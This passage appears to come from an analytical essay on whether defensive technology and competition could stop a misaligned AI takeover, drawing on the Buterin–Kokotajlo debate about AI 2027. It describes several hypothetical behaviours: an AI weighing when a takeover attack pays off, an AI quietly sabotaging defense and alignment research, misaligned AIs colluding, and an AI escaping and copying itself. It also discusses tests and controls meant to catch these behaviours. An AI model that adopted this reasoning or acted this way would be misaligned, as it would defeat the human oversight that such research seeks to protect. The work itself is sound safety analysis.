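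He claims only that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if the attack would probably fail in part, not that people would win cleanly. Whether it attacks also depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose that complete control is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attack is worth 0 and waiting is worth *w*. The AI gains by attacking only if its chance of success is greater than *w*. An AI that expects to keep nearly everything it wants might have a *w* of 0.9, so even an 80% chance of success would not be enough. An AI that expects people to replace it next month might have a *w* of 0.05 and attack with a 10% chance. Imperfect defenses are therefore more likely to deter an established AI than one that expects to be replaced soon. Consensus-1 is established, and in the scenario it waits unusually long because it wants to be sure of winning.

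### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's reply applies d/acc, a program he had been developing since 2023. The "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin (2025) explains the combination in *d/acc* by considering what happens without each part.

Buterin argues that faster technology without an emphasis on defense leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a ruler who offers protection and never gives up power. Without decentralization, the authority in charge of safety can become the danger. He cites COVID-19, where government-funded virus research may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He wants protection that doesn't depend on good people or good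 AIs being in charge.

He therefore prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Clean air in every building makes people harder to infect, whoever the attacker is. Finding every possible attacker would require near-universal surveillance. Rival countries would not accept a single authority with that much power, and a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

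Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that armor is better where it is available, but societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armor. He would decide case by case, and he thinks that for superintelligence, armor is not enough and the most powerful AIs have to be aligned. Biodefense supports deciding case by case, since screening DNA orders is a way of catching attackers and costs far less than refitting every building.

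The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most convincing was that it would take too long. The approach might work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but some of his critics expected it within about six. One of his answers was legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. A power company or laboratory would then have a strong financial reason to secure its machines beforehand.

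If that was not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep working. The same signatures would cover every chip, so a government could not keep its military's chips running while everyone else's stopped. Buterin considers this a temporary measure because an AI that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He wants to use the delay to build defenses, much as Cotra wants to use crunch time.

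### Who would build the defenses

Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and that a friendly AI could prepare for any particular attack, including a biological one. His main objection was that by 2030 there would be no friendly AI able to make those preparations. OpenBrain would have absorbed its competitors or driven them out of business. The second-strongest AI, which Buterin expected to install the filters, would be on the attacker's side. Politicians would have no trustworthy adviser nearly as capable as the AI trying to persuade them.

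Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. Nearly all new defensive technology in the scenario would come from AI, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defense threatened the takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a bad version. Demski also thought that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans can anticipate and prepare for.

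Buterin discussed a related problem with 80,000 Hours. The cryptographer Wei Dai had argued that AI will open up many new technologies, and attackers might need only one that defenders can't counter. If defenders have a 90% chance of blocking each of ten independent kinds of attack, they have a 35% chance of blocking all ten. Buterin replied that a strong defense in one area can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Cannons made castles useless, but he doubts that war as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This comparison is reassuring only if defenders survive the first attack, as states usually survived losing a castle.

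Even a country that survived would face an opponent with a large army. Kokotajlo pointed out that France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Buterin had hoped that local authorities would be in charge of physical security, using their own technology. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who joined the discussion, doubted that police forces could compete with a national military, but suggested that the military could use AI from several companies. Kokotajlo expected the government to reject this because it would slow the race with China and because officials would already trust OpenBrain's AI.

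Buterin and Kokotajlo therefore disagree less about filters and software than about who will control the factories. They agree on some policy. Both think relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous, and Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate advanced AI development together. Both also think defenses have a better chance if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

### How much a lead matters

Kokotajlo feared that even a friendly AI would lose if it were six months behind. Forethought's Tom Davidson replied that six months should not matter much, because both taking over and building physical defenses would take years. The scenario's dates support him. OpenBrain's first superintelligence appears in November 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so a rival six months behind would still have about two years to install filters.

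But the advantage from a six-month lead depends on how fast the economies grow. If two robot economies both double every *T* months and one is *L* months behind the other, the leader's economy is 2^(*L* ÷ *T*) times as large.

| Time to double | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times as large | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
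| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect an independent robot economy to double in about a year at first, and perhaps eventually in weeks. A follower in the top row could still fight back, while one in the bottom right corner could not. The leader's advantage stays constant as long as the doubling time does. If growth speeds up, the advantage widens, as Buterin acknowledged in the 2024 interview. In the worst case, he said, one company makes a sudden breakthrough and uses it to find all the other breakthroughs before anyone else can.

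A larger economy helps an attacker far more on a battlefield than against air filters. Once installed, a filter stops the same particles whether the attacker has 1.4 or 64 times as many factories. Davidson's argument is therefore convincing for clean air and secure software, and Kokotajlo's for armies.

Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the takeoff and at least one of them had an aligned AI. In 2026, OpenAI was only weeks behind Anthropic in hacking. Kokotajlo doubts that an aligned AI would be among the leaders, because he expects the extra work of making an AI safe to delay a company by more than three months.

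Even when people have time to build a defense, they may not do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, asked in the same discussion where he could find an AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged. He argued that if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, somebody should have built one before the harm began. He added that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses. Buterin had made much the same complaint in 2024, saying that clean air and similar measures needed at most $5 billion of public money and still weren't happening.

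Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, because the defensive tool came early even though many of the repairs came late. So Yudkowsky's argument is stronger as a warning about using defenses than about inventing them. The AI companies at least say they will try to provide defenses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that defense would be a primary focus when the company deploys its AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also warned against using the need for defensive AI as an excuse for recklessness.

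### Quiet sabotage

A misaligned AI could undermine defenses without refusing to work on them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does most of its alignment research properly and holds back only on the small part that might expose it. Kokotajlo expected the same with defenses. OpenBrain and its AI could make a show of funding many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would prevent a takeover. Experts disagree about which defenses matter most, so the gaps would not prove anything.

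To test whether an AI is holding back, Davidson proposed that the company ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop.

Suppose the AI deliberately leaves out three ideas. If the experts have a 50% chance of thinking of each one, they will find at least one 88% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, they will find at least one 27% of the time. A clever AI would leave out the ideas that people are least likely to have. It could also list every good project and then do bad work on some of them, so people would have to test the finished products as well.

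Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on the results. He compared OpenBrain's employees to the public today. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list ten ways to prevent it. He thought it quite plausible that OpenAI was doing none of them, yet there was no outcry, because people can't agree on whether a company is behaving badly or just differently from how they would like. Finnveden answered that OpenAI would respond if the government and most of the public demanded it, and that employees have similar power over their own AI. Kokotajlo granted this for a company that distrusts its AI, but he had imagined one where the leaders trust it and only a few junior employees are suspicious.

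Davidson agreed that a company probably wouldn't make the effort, and wasn't sure how much the test would help. Still, the test takes few resources, and a company could try it before its AI is capable of hiding much. A record of what honest but weaker models miss would also help people tell whether a later omission is sabotage or an ordinary mistake.

### Several misaligned AIs

Competition between companies protects people only if at least one of the competing AIs is aligned with their interests. Suppose each leading AI has a 20% chance of being aligned, independently of the others.

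| Leading AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that at least one is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 49% | 99% |
| 5 | 67% | Over 99.9% |

More competitors make it more likely that at least one AI is friendly, but they also make it almost certain that at least one is hostile, so the world depends on its defenses. Demski argued that the middle column may be too optimistic because companies train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs may share the same faults. If they all turned out the same way, the chance of having an aligned one would stay at 20% no matter how many there were.

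Finnveden worried that several misaligned AIs would work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead. A single informer could expose the rest, and people could reward it through contracts and courts. An AI that plans to break the law and deceive its makers has less to offer its partners, who have good reason to doubt its promises. Another reader noted that an AI might prefer humanity's offer of 80% of all future resources to a three-way split with other AIs.

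Finnveden favored offering such deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubted that people would offer enough, and expected that they would eventually be unable to tell which AI was lying. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought any agreement with a superintelligence would be worthless, since people could not enforce it once the AI no longer needed them. An informer is probably most useful while people can still check its evidence, such as a record of another AI trying to copy itself out of the company.

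*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, explores a closer race. Two American companies are one month behind OpenBrain, and they merge around an aligned AI called Elara-3. Agent-4 escapes, allies with China's AI and spreads copies of itself around the world. The two misaligned AIs gather weapons but put their chance of a successful takeover at 10%, so they negotiate, and humanity survives but gives up three-quarters of space.

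Kokotajlo liked this version but found it a bit too fast and too optimistic. Its main author had also made alignment slightly easier and the government more competent than in *AI 2027*, so the closer race only partly explains the happier ending. The deal depends on inspectors being able to check that nobody is secretly training a more powerful AI. At first countries have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and later they install devices that verify what the machines are doing. The AI Futures Project notes that these measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

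### Defenses that need little trust in AI

If people can't tell whether an AI is aligned, it helps to choose defenses that they can test without its help.

| Defense | How people can test it | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators and air filters | Measure how many particles get through | Very little |
| Offline backups | Restore them on a separate computer | That nobody had tampered with the data before copying it |
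| Software with machine-checked proofs | Run the proof through an independent checker | The checker and the description of what the software should do |
| AI-designed vaccine | Run clinical trials | That it causes no harm after the trials end |
| AI that looks for outbreaks | Add harmless test sequences to its samples | That it also reports real threats |
| Personal AI adviser | Compare its advice with that of other AIs | The goals of all these AIs |
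| AI-controlled drones | Hold exercises | That the AI behaves the same way in a real conflict |

The defenses near the top each do one simple thing, and people can measure how well. Those near the bottom involve judgment, and an AI could pass every test and still betray its users when it matters. Buterin's plan to protect people from manipulation has this problem because it relies on a personal AI. The plan would need many independent developers, or models simple enough for people to understand.

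Ruthenis would not even trust the proofs. He expects a superintelligence to exploit errors in the proof checker, or to prove something that people misunderstand. Using several checkers that people wrote before any such AI existed would reduce the danger from errors, but not from misunderstanding. Another commenter suggested that an AI could supply air filters that stop every virus except the one it plans to release. That would be difficult with an ordinary filter, which traps particles without recognizing them, and a laboratory could test the filter with particles of many sizes.

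An AI also can't sabotage equipment that people made, tested and installed before the AI existed. But it could attack in other ways. A respirator doesn't protect against a drone, and the filters wouldn't stop an AI from gaining power by giving excellent advice. In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to stay in control in December 2027, two and a half years before the biological attack. Clean air might have saved many lives in 2030, but by then the AIs already ran the economy, the armies and most of the government.
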